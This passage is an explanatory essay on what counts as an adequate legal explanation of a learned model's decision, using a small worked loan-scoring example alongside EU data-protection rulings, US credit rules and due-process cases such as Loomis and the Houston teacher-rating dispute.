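# What counts as an adequate explanation of a learned model's decision in court

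## What is there to explain when a learned model decides?

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers fitted to data rather than on rules a person wrote. Lenders use learned models to score applicants, insurers use them to route claims, and employers use them to sift job applications. People who lose out sometimes sue, and then someone has to explain the decision in front of an opponent with a strong motive to attack the explanation. Courts have long dealt with human decision-makers, whom a lawyer can ask for their reasons. It is harder to get reasons from a learned model. The model has several parts, made by different people at different times, and an explanation may concern any of them.

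### From past loans to a refusal

*Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for US federal judges, describes each stage of a model's development, from stating the problem through data, fitting and testing to use in the field. At a lender, managers typically start by deciding what to predict, such as whether a borrower will default. Analysts then gather records of past borrowers, the training data, in which each record pairs facts about a person (the inputs) with an outcome (the label). The choice of label matters because a model fitted to whether past loan officers said yes, rather than to whether borrowers repaid, will reproduce the officers' habits instead of picking up patterns in repayment.

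Programmers then supply source code to fit the model and apply it. The fitting code adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside the model, until the outputs closely match the labels. The rest of the code combines a new applicant's inputs with the fitted weights to produce a score. The lender compares the score with a cut-off, and a loan officer or another program acts on the result. In mathematical terms, the lender has learned a function *f* from past pairs of inputs and labels, and computes *f(x)* for a new applicant *x*. Real applicants have dozens or hundreds of inputs.

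Baker and Hobart stress that people make choices at every step. They also point out that the finished model can contain connections nobody chose. For example, a zip code often correlates with an area's demographics, and a fitting procedure can pick up that correlation even though no programmer specified it.

A model small enough to check by hand makes this easier to see. It has three inputs, each either 0 or 1:

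- A is 1 if the applicant has a low income.
- B is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history.
- C is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain group of postcodes.

The score is 20A + 10B, plus 30 if B and C are both 1. The lender refuses the loan if the score is 50 or more. Of the eight possible kinds of applicant, the lender refuses only the one with all three features, who scores 20 + 10 + 30 = 60. The next highest score is 40, for an applicant with a short history and the wrong postcode but an adequate income.

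The programmers wrote code that could assign a number to any input or combination of inputs, and the fitting procedure set that number to 30 for a short credit history in those postcodes. Nobody at the lender wrote a rule against people with that combination. The postcode alone adds nothing to anyone's score.

Suppose the applicant now asks why the lender refused. Each part of the system supplies an answer.

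| Part | Answer to "Why did the lender refuse me?" |
|---|---|
| Training data | The outcomes of past borrowers led the fitting procedure to add 30 for a short history combined with the postcode group. |
| Source code | The program applies the fitted weights and compares the total with a cut-off. |
| Weights | Low income counts 20, short history 10, and short history with the postcode group another 30. |
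| Inputs | The applicant's file had a 1 in all three places. |
| Score and cut-off | The score was 60, and the lender had set the limit at 50. |
| Person or system acting on the score | The lender's procedure turns a score of 50 or more into a refusal. |

All of these answers are true, and they are useful to different people. An applicant whose file wrongly records a short credit history needs to know about the inputs. An applicant who suspects that the postcode group stands in for ethnicity will want the weights and probably the training data.

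The issue in the last row is litigated more than one might expect, because defendants often argue that a human made the decision. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a suit in which two Black homeowners accuse the insurer State Farm of giving Black policyholders' claims extra scrutiny. State Farm admitted to using almost two dozen automated tools but argued that employees handled each claim at their own discretion. If a court accepts that argument, the claimants may be unable to sue as a class, because a class must challenge a common practice. The same argument can backfire when a company has promised human decisions. UnitedHealth said its nH Predict model only guided physicians' decisions about post-acute care, but its policies promised patients that physicians would make those decisions, and the claimants' breach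 of contract claims went ahead on the theory that the model had made them instead.

US credit rules specifically address decisions that combine a score with human judgment. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve publishes, the lender must take its stated reasons for a refusal from whichever component the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both.

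### Three questions about one decision

In ordinary speech almost any clarifying information counts as an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, wanted something narrower that would fit what the law already asks of human decision-makers. For them an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input determined or influenced the output, and so it should answer at least one of these questions:

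1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

In the loan example, the question about change is easy to answer. The score would be 40 without the low income, 20 without the short history, and 30 without the postcode, so any one of these changes would have secured the loan. Comparing cases is also easy. Two applicants with low incomes and short histories, one inside the postcode group and one outside, score 60 and 30, and the postcode accounts for the whole difference. The main factors are much harder to name, because half the score comes from the combination of short history and postcode, and the formula does not divide those 30 points between them.

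Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude from their list that a model's decision can be explained without tracing every number through the model, just as a person's reasons can be learned without tracing signals through their neurons. One can instead vary the inputs and see how the output changes. If changing only a loan applicant's recorded race changes the result, race played a part, and this test doesn't require the lender to reveal its trade secrets. They therefore recommend holding AI systems, for now, to about the same standard of explanation as people.

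The argument works when the disputed factor is one of the model's inputs, but less well otherwise. The loan model has no field for race, so varying the postcode can show that the postcode mattered but not whether it was a proxy for race. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the parties in litigation often settle which factors matter only after the event, and that no one can look for proxies for age in data that never recorded age. They also note that a doctor can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis later, whereas a computer system can support a later explanation only if someone designed it to keep the necessary records.

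All three questions concern a particular decision, so an answer to any of them is a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model treats everybody. In the loan example, the global explanation is one line of arithmetic. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), no general method can summarise the whole behaviour of a complex model, and so most explanation methods are local. Many are also post-hoc, meaning that a separate program computes the explanation after the decision without changing the model. A local explanation of one person's result may not apply to another person. The postcode adds 30 points to the refused applicant's score but nothing to the score of a neighbour with a long credit history.

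### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the lender writes, "We refused your application because of your low income and short credit history. Your postcode played no part." The letter is false, because an applicant with the same income and credit history but a different postcode scores 30 and gets the loan. Most readers would still believe the letter, since both reasons are familiar and sensible.

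Researchers describe this gap with two terms, "plausible" and "faithful". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) took the terms from earlier work and urged researchers to keep them apart. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case there, because of the legal consequences. This danger is unusually high when language models explain their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, a 2024 paper, argues that such explanations are plausible by default because of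 how developers train the models.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Showing that people perform better with the explanation does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model relied on. A judge or jury that finds an explanation convincing has therefore learned very little about whether it is true, and somebody still has to test it against the model.

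The trouble is that accepted tests can give opposite results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several, two of which fit the loan example if "removing" a factor means setting it to 0. One test removes the factors that an explanation names and rewards a large fall in the score. The other keeps only the named factors and rewards a score that stays close to the original. Now let the lender send a letter giving two reasons:

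| Reasons named | Score after removing them | Score after keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, short history | 0 | 30 |
| Low income, postcode | 10 | 20 |
| Short history, postcode | 20 | 40 |

The removal test ranks the letter naming low income and short history first and the letter naming short history and postcode last. The keep-only test ranks the letter naming short history and postcode first. A lender that would rather not mention postcodes can therefore cite the removal test, a respectable method, to justify leaving them out.

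Shanklin and colleagues think the meaning of "faithful" depends on how people use the explanation, including the legal rules that govern that use, so they do not expect more research to show that one of these tests is the correct one. That seems right for litigation, where the claim itself usually determines what the explanation must establish. Faithfulness is still not a matter of taste, since the letter that denied any role for the postcode is wrong on any reading of the term. No test observes a model's reasoning directly, and for that reason *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

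How much this slack matters depends on who is using it. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as an engineer looking for a fault in a model or a company building a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most informative explanation available. In an adversarial setting, interests conflict. A bank that has refused a loan and expects a discrimination claim gains from an explanation that makes the decision hard to contest, while the applicant gains from one that makes it easier. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable in adversarial settings, a stronger claim that depends on how those methods work. But the incentive problem exists with any method, and it applies to claimants too, because their experts are equally free to pick the test that suits them.

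Most explanation methods come from cooperative settings. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) notes that their designers often had machine-learning engineers in mind. It also notes that engineers who get conflicting explanations have no reliable way to choose between them and tend to favour the method that matches their intuition. This is tolerable for engineers, who can always examine the model again, but a litigant may get only one look, on terms that the other side has negotiated.

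### When an explanation is due, and from whom

An explanation may be necessary at five points in a dispute, and the burden does not always fall on the same party. In most legal systems, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), each party must generally prove its own claims and loses on any point left unproven, with exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. Some systems also separate the burden of production (bringing enough evidence to put a point in issue) from the burden of persuasion (convincing the court). The account below mainly follows the American pattern.

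Before any lawsuit, a US lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant of the principal reasons, even if the applicant alleges no wrongdoing. The Federal Reserve's text of the commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors actually scored, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the loan example, a notice could list income, length of credit history and postcode without mentioning the combination that added 30 points.

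During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can compel the other to hand over evidence, the party asking must first justify its request. In federal courts, the evidence must be relevant, and the effort of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Cen and colleagues describe the result as a Catch-22, because a refused applicant must show why the model's weights matter before seeing them, but needs the weights to show this. Even a successful request may not be enough, because the lender will usually also hold the data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and tools that an outsider needs to make sense of the model. Many of the cases they studied settled or ended before trial, so an explanation may be used mainly during discovery or not at all.

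Whoever offers evidence must show that it is admissible, meaning that the court will consider it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the standard for expert testimony in US federal courts. A lender that relies on a chart of its model's most important inputs has to defend that chart, just as an applicant's expert has to defend any experiments run on the model.

In many civil cases, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the claimant first presents evidence of a wrongful decision, and the defendant must then produce an innocent explanation or concede. How much the claimant must show varies with the claim. Under strict liability, which applies to some defective products, the defendant's reasons and any explanation of them are irrelevant. Most discrimination claims require some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reported in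 2017 that in a few fields, including employment and housing, statistics showing unequal outcomes could be enough to shift the burden of explanation.

Courts usually demand the least of a decision-maker when they review a public body's decision. A US court reviewing an agency's decision generally presumes it correct, and the agency need only show that it did not act arbitrarily. Challengers in other countries can face similar difficulty. Cen and colleagues discuss *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a challenge to a visa refusal in which the government described its Chinook software as a display that helps officers read applications. The applicant did not get the officers' working notes or the output of a linked risk indicator, because the court did not find them relevant, and so could not show that the software had shaped the refusal.

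### A working test of adequacy

No single document could serve at all of these stages. A short list of reasons may satisfy the notice rules and be useless at trial. But the same three requirements can apply at every stage to an explanatory artifact, meaning anything a party offers to explain a decision, from source code to a diagram of a model's internal workings. The artifact should be faithful to what the model did, it should answer the legal question the dispute raises, and an opponent should be able to check it.

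A faithful explanation can still be inadequate. A printout of the weights in the loan example is an accurate account of the model, but a court cannot tell from it whether the postcode group is a proxy for ethnicity. Even an accurate answer to the right question may be worth little as evidence if the other side cannot check it. Cen and colleagues point out that developers update and retire their models. If the lender has replaced the model and kept no copy, the lender's statement that the postcode made the difference may be true, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

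An explanation can be checked without full access to the model's internals. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose changing the inputs slightly and counting how often the explanation's predictions match the model's outputs. One such comparison is enough to disprove the letter's claim that the postcode played no role, because setting C to 0 and leaving the rest of the file unchanged lowers the score from 60 to 30.

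## What must people be told so that they can contest a decision?

The refused applicant in the loan example can disprove the lender's letter with one comparison, but only after learning that the model uses postcodes. Several laws require organisations to tell people such things even if nobody has sued. This duty comes mainly from data protection law in Europe, and in the United States from credit law for lenders and the Constitution for public bodies. These laws are all meant to let people contest decisions, but judges and regulators disagree about how much information a person needs to do so. Some ask for an explanation the person can understand, and others want enough material for somebody to redo the calculation.

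### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The most detailed European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, and told her that her credit was not good enough.

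The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency gave CK a score and stated that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), saw an obvious contradiction between this information, which implied that her credit was very good, and the operator's refusal. It thought the agency's information was highly likely to be false.

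By then CK had already won once. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain itself, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found, in a final judgment, that the agency had broken the law. The agency added nothing to what it had told her. The City of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the judgment, declined to do so because it considered the old information sufficient. CK challenged that refusal, and the Verwaltungsgericht Wien now had to work out exactly what the agency owed her. It appointed a university professor as its expert, who listed four items:

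- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. In the loan example, the lender would have to hand over the three 1s in the applicant's file, the formula 20A + 10B + 30BC, the points for each part, and a year of other people's scores. The applicant, or more likely a hired expert, could then recompute the score of 60.

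The Court of Justice started from the purpose of the right instead of adopting this list. Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows a person to express a view on an automated decision and to contest it, which nobody can do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because most people could not follow it. The agency cannot argue that its system is too complicated to explain.

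The ruling holds that disclosing a complex formula is not enough by itself, but the loan formula is so short that it might well pass. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender following this suggestion might write that an adequate income, a longer credit history or a different postcode would each have secured the loan. That letter would be short and faithful, and it would reveal that postcodes matter. But the Court did not specify which changes a company must report, and a letter that mentioned only income would also be true.

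The words "actually applied" matter most for CK's own problem, the flattering score. The Court considered two possible causes. The agency might never have shown CK the profile it sent to the operator, in which case she could demand that profile under her general right of access to her data. Or the agency might have produced one result by "equal weighting" while the operator received another, in which case the agency had to explain the difference. In either case, explaining a calculation other than the one actually applied does not satisfy Article 15.

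The Court gave CK less help with finding out whether an explanation is true. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to check it, since otherwise any company could give false information. The Court of Justice replied that people can verify their own data through the general right of access, but it did not require disclosure of the material they would need to verify the scoring. CK can therefore check that the agency has her correct date of birth, but she may need someone else to test how the agency used it.

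That somebody could be a regulator or a judge. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but it depends on officials having the time and skill to examine a scoring system. More than five years passed between CK's final judgment in Austria and the ruling in Luxembourg.

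### Whose decision was it?

The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* applies only to automated decisions, and in credit scoring the agency that supplies the score and the shop or bank that receives it can each say the other made the decision. The Court of Justice had already addressed this problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, had told an applicant who had been refused a loan her score and, in outline, how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender usually could not give one because it does not know how the agency calculated the score.

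Austrian authorities soon applied both rulings. Less than two weeks after the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the country's data protection authority sent a circular to the credit agencies' trade body (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, that the explanation had to address the individual case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

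In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for another complainant, apparently against the same agency that had scored CK. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the agency had denied making automated decisions and said it held no specific scores for this person. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies two scores, both meaning "very good creditworthiness". The court rejected the agency's trade secrecy claim because the agency never identified the secrets or submitted them to the court, despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain.

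A decision by the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier shows what such an explanation must contain. In October 2023 a man applied online, through a service provider, for electricity and gas. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier, which handled up to 10,000 applications a month, had automatically looked up his score. KSV1870 argued that the supplier had made the decision and that its method was a trade secret, so that it owed the man only the general principle. The authority found that KSV1870 had itself made an unlawful automated decision by calculating the score and passing it on. It ordered both companies to state:

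- which of the man's data went into the score, and by what mathematical and statistical principles
- how much each input mattered and how it influenced the result
- how the score could affect whether he gets, keeps or loses a contract

An average person had to be able to understand all of this easily. The order required more than the Court of Justice's suggestion about varied data, which a company could follow by saying that a higher income would have changed the outcome, without explaining what the other inputs did. It did not require the formula that the Viennese expert had asked for.

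Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited who can claim this (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring. A lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because shops use such scores when they decide whether to let customers pay later. The Supreme Administrative Court annulled that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that any particular decision about the man followed from the score, and the mere possibility of one is not enough. This reading fits *SCHUFA*, but it means people have to show what a shop did with their score before they can learn how the agency scored them, and the shop may never have told them. Cen and colleagues found a similar circular problem in American discovery.

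A company can also avoid the duty by pointing to an employee who approved the result, since the GDPR right covers only decisions taken solely by automated means. *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2020) begins with an Uber driver whose account the company's software had flagged. He had driven for two years with high ratings. Uber dismissed him for "fraudulent activities", gave no details and refused his request for a meeting. In March 2021 an Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to give him more information, though not on the ground that the dismissal was automated. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of an automated decision.

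The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in April 2023. Uber said that specialists had reviewed the dismissals, but it could not show that they had done much more than approve them, and the court treated some of the dismissals as automated decisions. Human review therefore helps a company only if it can prove what the reviewer considered. The court also found automated decisions in some of the systems that the two companies used to allocate work and rate drivers. It held that drivers were entitled to know which factors were used and how much weight each carried, and that the companies could not refuse by citing trade secrecy in general terms.

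Mostowy argued that a right to contest a decision must include a right to an explanation of that particular decision, and that experiments on the model and statements about what it would decide if the inputs changed would serve this right best. Scholars disputed this at the time. The Court of Justice has since reached much the same result, although it found the right in Article 15, not in Article 22 as Mostowy had.

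The EU's AI Act deals with human involvement more directly. Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a person can demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR, but the article would matter more to an applicant whose score went to a loan officer.

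On a plain reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has been in force since 2 August 2026, when the Act as a whole began to apply. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main duties for Annex III high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and many summaries, including Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, report that the high-risk obligations are on hold. But the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

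A lender still has two arguments against an applicant who relies on Article 86. It can say that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, because the provision that classifies them is in the postponed part of the Act. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed chapter applies, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. The applicant can answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers chose exactly which sections to delay and left this article alone. The applicant seems to have the stronger argument about the date, but the exemption for older systems is harder to get around. For a fully automated refusal, the GDPR remains the safer basis, although Kowalski noted in August 2026 that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

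### Four reasons on an American credit notice

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, apply whether a loan officer or a learned model makes the decision, so a refused applicant does not have to show that a machine made it. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

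The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It may not say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires the lender to disclose every principal reason, even one the applicant will find baffling, such as the age of their car.

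The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers Regulation B, addressed learned models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its model is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit because of where the customer shops may need to say more than "purchasing history". Circulars are guidance that an agency can withdraw, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

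Regulation B does not specify how a lender should pick the principal reasons from a score. The commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows others that give similar results. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with either the people who only just passed or everyone who applied. It then reports the factors on which the applicant did worst relative to that group's average.

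These comparisons can give different results, even in the loan example. Suppose the eight possible kinds of applicant are equally common. The people who only just passed have 40 points and differ from the refused applicant only in having an adequate income.

| Source of points | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20 | 0 | 10 |
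| Short history | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Short history with the postcode group | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |

The refused applicant is worse than those who barely passed only on income, by 20 points, so the notice would give income as the sole reason. If the comparison is with all applicants instead, the refused applicant is 22.5 points worse on the combination of short history and postcode, 10 on income and 5 on short history alone. The notice would then list the combination first, and the lender would have to mention the postcode.

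Both notices would be accurate. The one that mentions only income would help an applicant who wants to reapply, because a higher income would secure the loan, but it is useless to one who suspects that the postcode group is a proxy for ethnicity. That applicant could object that the postcode was a principal reason regardless of the comparison, since the score would have been 30 without it. But the lender would have followed a method that the commentary expressly allows. Lenders with more complex models now often choose their reasons by feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs and leaves lenders with similar choices.

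### When the government relies on a score

Public bodies in the United States must also provide due process. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state may not take away a person's liberty or property without it, and it normally includes notice of the reasons and a fair chance to answer them. Three cases show how courts have applied this requirement when the reason was at least partly a number from a computer.

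In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The report rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. Loomis saw the scores and the answers about himself used to calculate them. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, and neither Loomis nor the judge knew how it weighted those answers.

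The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this was enough because Loomis could correct any wrong answers and argue that the score did not fit him. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry warnings, including that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders as higher risks than it should.

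Under the *Loomis* standard, the refused loan applicant would learn that the file contains three 1s and that the score is 60. The applicant could dispute the short credit history if it were wrong, but could not discover that the postcode adds points only in combination with a short history, and so could not argue that this is unfair. The court accepted that limitation because it regarded the judge as the real decision-maker. State Farm made the same argument about its claims staff, and the argument is only as strong as the evidence that the human would have decided the same way without the score. The trial judge in *Loomis* said afterwards that the decision would have been the same. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

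A year later, a federal court in Texas took a stricter view in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The school district rated teachers with software from SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. Teachers received their scores and some general information about the method, but not the code or data needed to recalculate a score. The district conceded that any attempt to recalculate one would fail. An expert for the teachers, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, also tried and failed to do so.

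The judge was particularly troubled that a mistake about one teacher could alter everyone else's scores, because the software calculated them together. The district would not correct a single score because that meant running the whole analysis again. In *Loomis*, the court had found it enough that the defendant could check the inputs, but the Houston judge thought that teachers with no way to verify their scores might have no meaningful chance to contest a dismissal, and sent the due process claim to trial. The judge did not order SAS to publish its code, reasoning that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the court should strike down the policy and leave the algorithm secret. The parties settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and no court decided how much disclosure would have been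 enough.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, unlike in either of these cases, the claimants eventually got the formula. Adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a tool that set their budgets for care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Many budgets fell in 2011, and the state's notices gave the new figures without properly explaining why they were lower. The state initially called the formula a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the cuts because people cannot sensibly appeal against a cut without knowing the reason for it.

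The claimants' experts found more serious problems in the tool itself. Its designers had thrown out most of the past records they had meant to use, many of them because they were incomplete or wrong, and the tool set budgets too low for a substantial share of participants. In 2016 the trial court held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. It ordered the state to repair the tool, test it regularly and give participants more help in appealing. A better notice would not have been enough, because even a clear and faithful explanation of the formula would not have made it less arbitrary. But the court could find the tool unreliable only because the experts had seen the formula and the data behind it.

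### Should judges set the standard?

The American decisions do not establish a single rule, and some scholars would regard that as a strength. Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic decisions and work out case by case what counts as a good one, creating a "common law of xAI" (explainable AI). A sentencing judge, a jury and a government agency need different kinds of explanation, and a court looking at real facts is better placed to tell them apart than a legislature writing one definition for all. Deeks also expects that agencies will buy or build systems whose results can be explained if they know judges will ask how an algorithm reached its result, and that developers will learn from the rulings which explanations are worth producing.

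Deeks contrasts this with a proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Tutt for a federal standard of explainability. The main objection comes from Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who doubted in 2017 that explanations would help much. They argued that most individuals cannot use the explanations they are likely to get, and that lawmakers might create rights to transparency that is not feasible or does not meet people's needs. Deeks replies that they overlook judges, who can use an explanation even if the person affected cannot, and can tailor it to what is feasible in the case.

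The Idaho case supports Deeks on this point. Few of the participants could have used a budget formula, but their lawyers and experts could, and the judge acted on what they found. One weakness of the proposal is that it needs a steady supply of judgments. The Houston case settled just before it might have produced a standard, and the standard in *Loomis* came from a court that, by one justice's account, did not understand the tool. Judges also see only the disputes people bring, and someone who receives an uninformative notice may never suspect there is anything to dispute. Regulation B is loose, but it covers every refused borrower without a lawsuit. Case law seems better suited to refining a general duty of that kind than to replacing it.

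### Intelligible or complete?

These rules are more alike than their wording suggests. They generally require information about the person's own case, so an explanation of how the model works is not enough. Where they require reasons, they require the ones actually used in the decision. The phrase is "actually applied" in Luxembourg and "actually scored" in the American commentary. Outside *Loomis*, a company or public body does not automatically win by claiming trade secrecy.

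They part ways on how much to disclose. The refused loan applicant would receive quite different answers under them:

| Standard | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Regulation B, comparison with those who just passed | The reason was income. |
| Regulation B, comparison with all applicants | The main reasons were the length of credit history, the postcode and income. |
| *Loomis* | The file contains three 1s and the score is 60. The weights are secret. |
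| The Court of Justice's suggestion | A higher income, a longer history or a different postcode would each have changed the result. |
| The Austrian order against KSV1870 | Low income and short history each raised the score, and the postcode raised it further because the history was short. |
| The Viennese expert's list | The full formula, the applicant's values, and a year of other people's scores. |

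Completeness and intelligibility hardly conflict when a model has three inputs, because the whole formula fits on one line, but they conflict seriously when it has several hundred. The Datenschutzbehörde ordered KSV1870 to provide information that was complete, transparent and intelligible, including the significance of each input. A company with a large model could give a complete explanation in a hundred-page document, which the Court of Justice would reject as unintelligible, or an intelligible one in a paragraph that leaves almost everything out.

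It is probably best to provide separate explanations for deciding whether to object and for proving that the decision was wrong. A short explanation is enough for someone deciding whether to object. To prove that the decision was wrong, the person or their expert needs enough information to recalculate it, as the Houston teachers did. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment allows for this by giving the individual the short explanation and sending disputed secrets to a court or regulator, but only if the company claims secrecy and the authority actually examines the material.

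Under this arrangement, the short explanation matters a great deal, because people rely on it to decide whether to ask for the long one. An applicant whose notice mentions only income has no reason to complain about postcodes, and in an American court would struggle to justify a request for the model's weights. A short explanation can omit the arithmetic with little harm, but if it omits an input that changed the result, the applicant may never find out that there was something to contest.

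## What must a claimant prove, and which explanation would prove it?

An applicant who learns that the postcode helped to sink a loan application still has to fit that fact to a legal claim. Every claim has elements, the facts a claimant must prove to win. They differ so much that an explanation can decide one lawsuit and be irrelevant to another about the same refusal. Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell (2022), in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*, therefore argue that experts should fit their explanations to the elements of the claim. For the claims that learned models most often provoke, the fit is roughly this:

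| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Where the proof usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Worse treatment because of a protected trait | What the designers intended, and what the model does with the trait or a stand-in for it |
| Disparate impact | A particular practice falls harder on a protected group | Results for many people, then the model itself if the defendant justifies the practice |
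| Breach of contract | A broken promise | The promise, and records of how the company really decided |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused harm | Design and testing records, and an account of the failure |
| Product defect | A defective product that caused harm | Performance, and safer designs that were available |
| Claims about knowledge or intent | What a person knew or meant | Testimony, emails and test results |

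### Disparate treatment, with a lower cut-off

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Whether a claimant can prove this depends heavily on how strictly the court reads "because of". American courts usually require but-for causation, which means that the outcome would not have happened without the factor. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes. In the loan example, all three features are but-for causes, since changing any one of them brings the score below 50.

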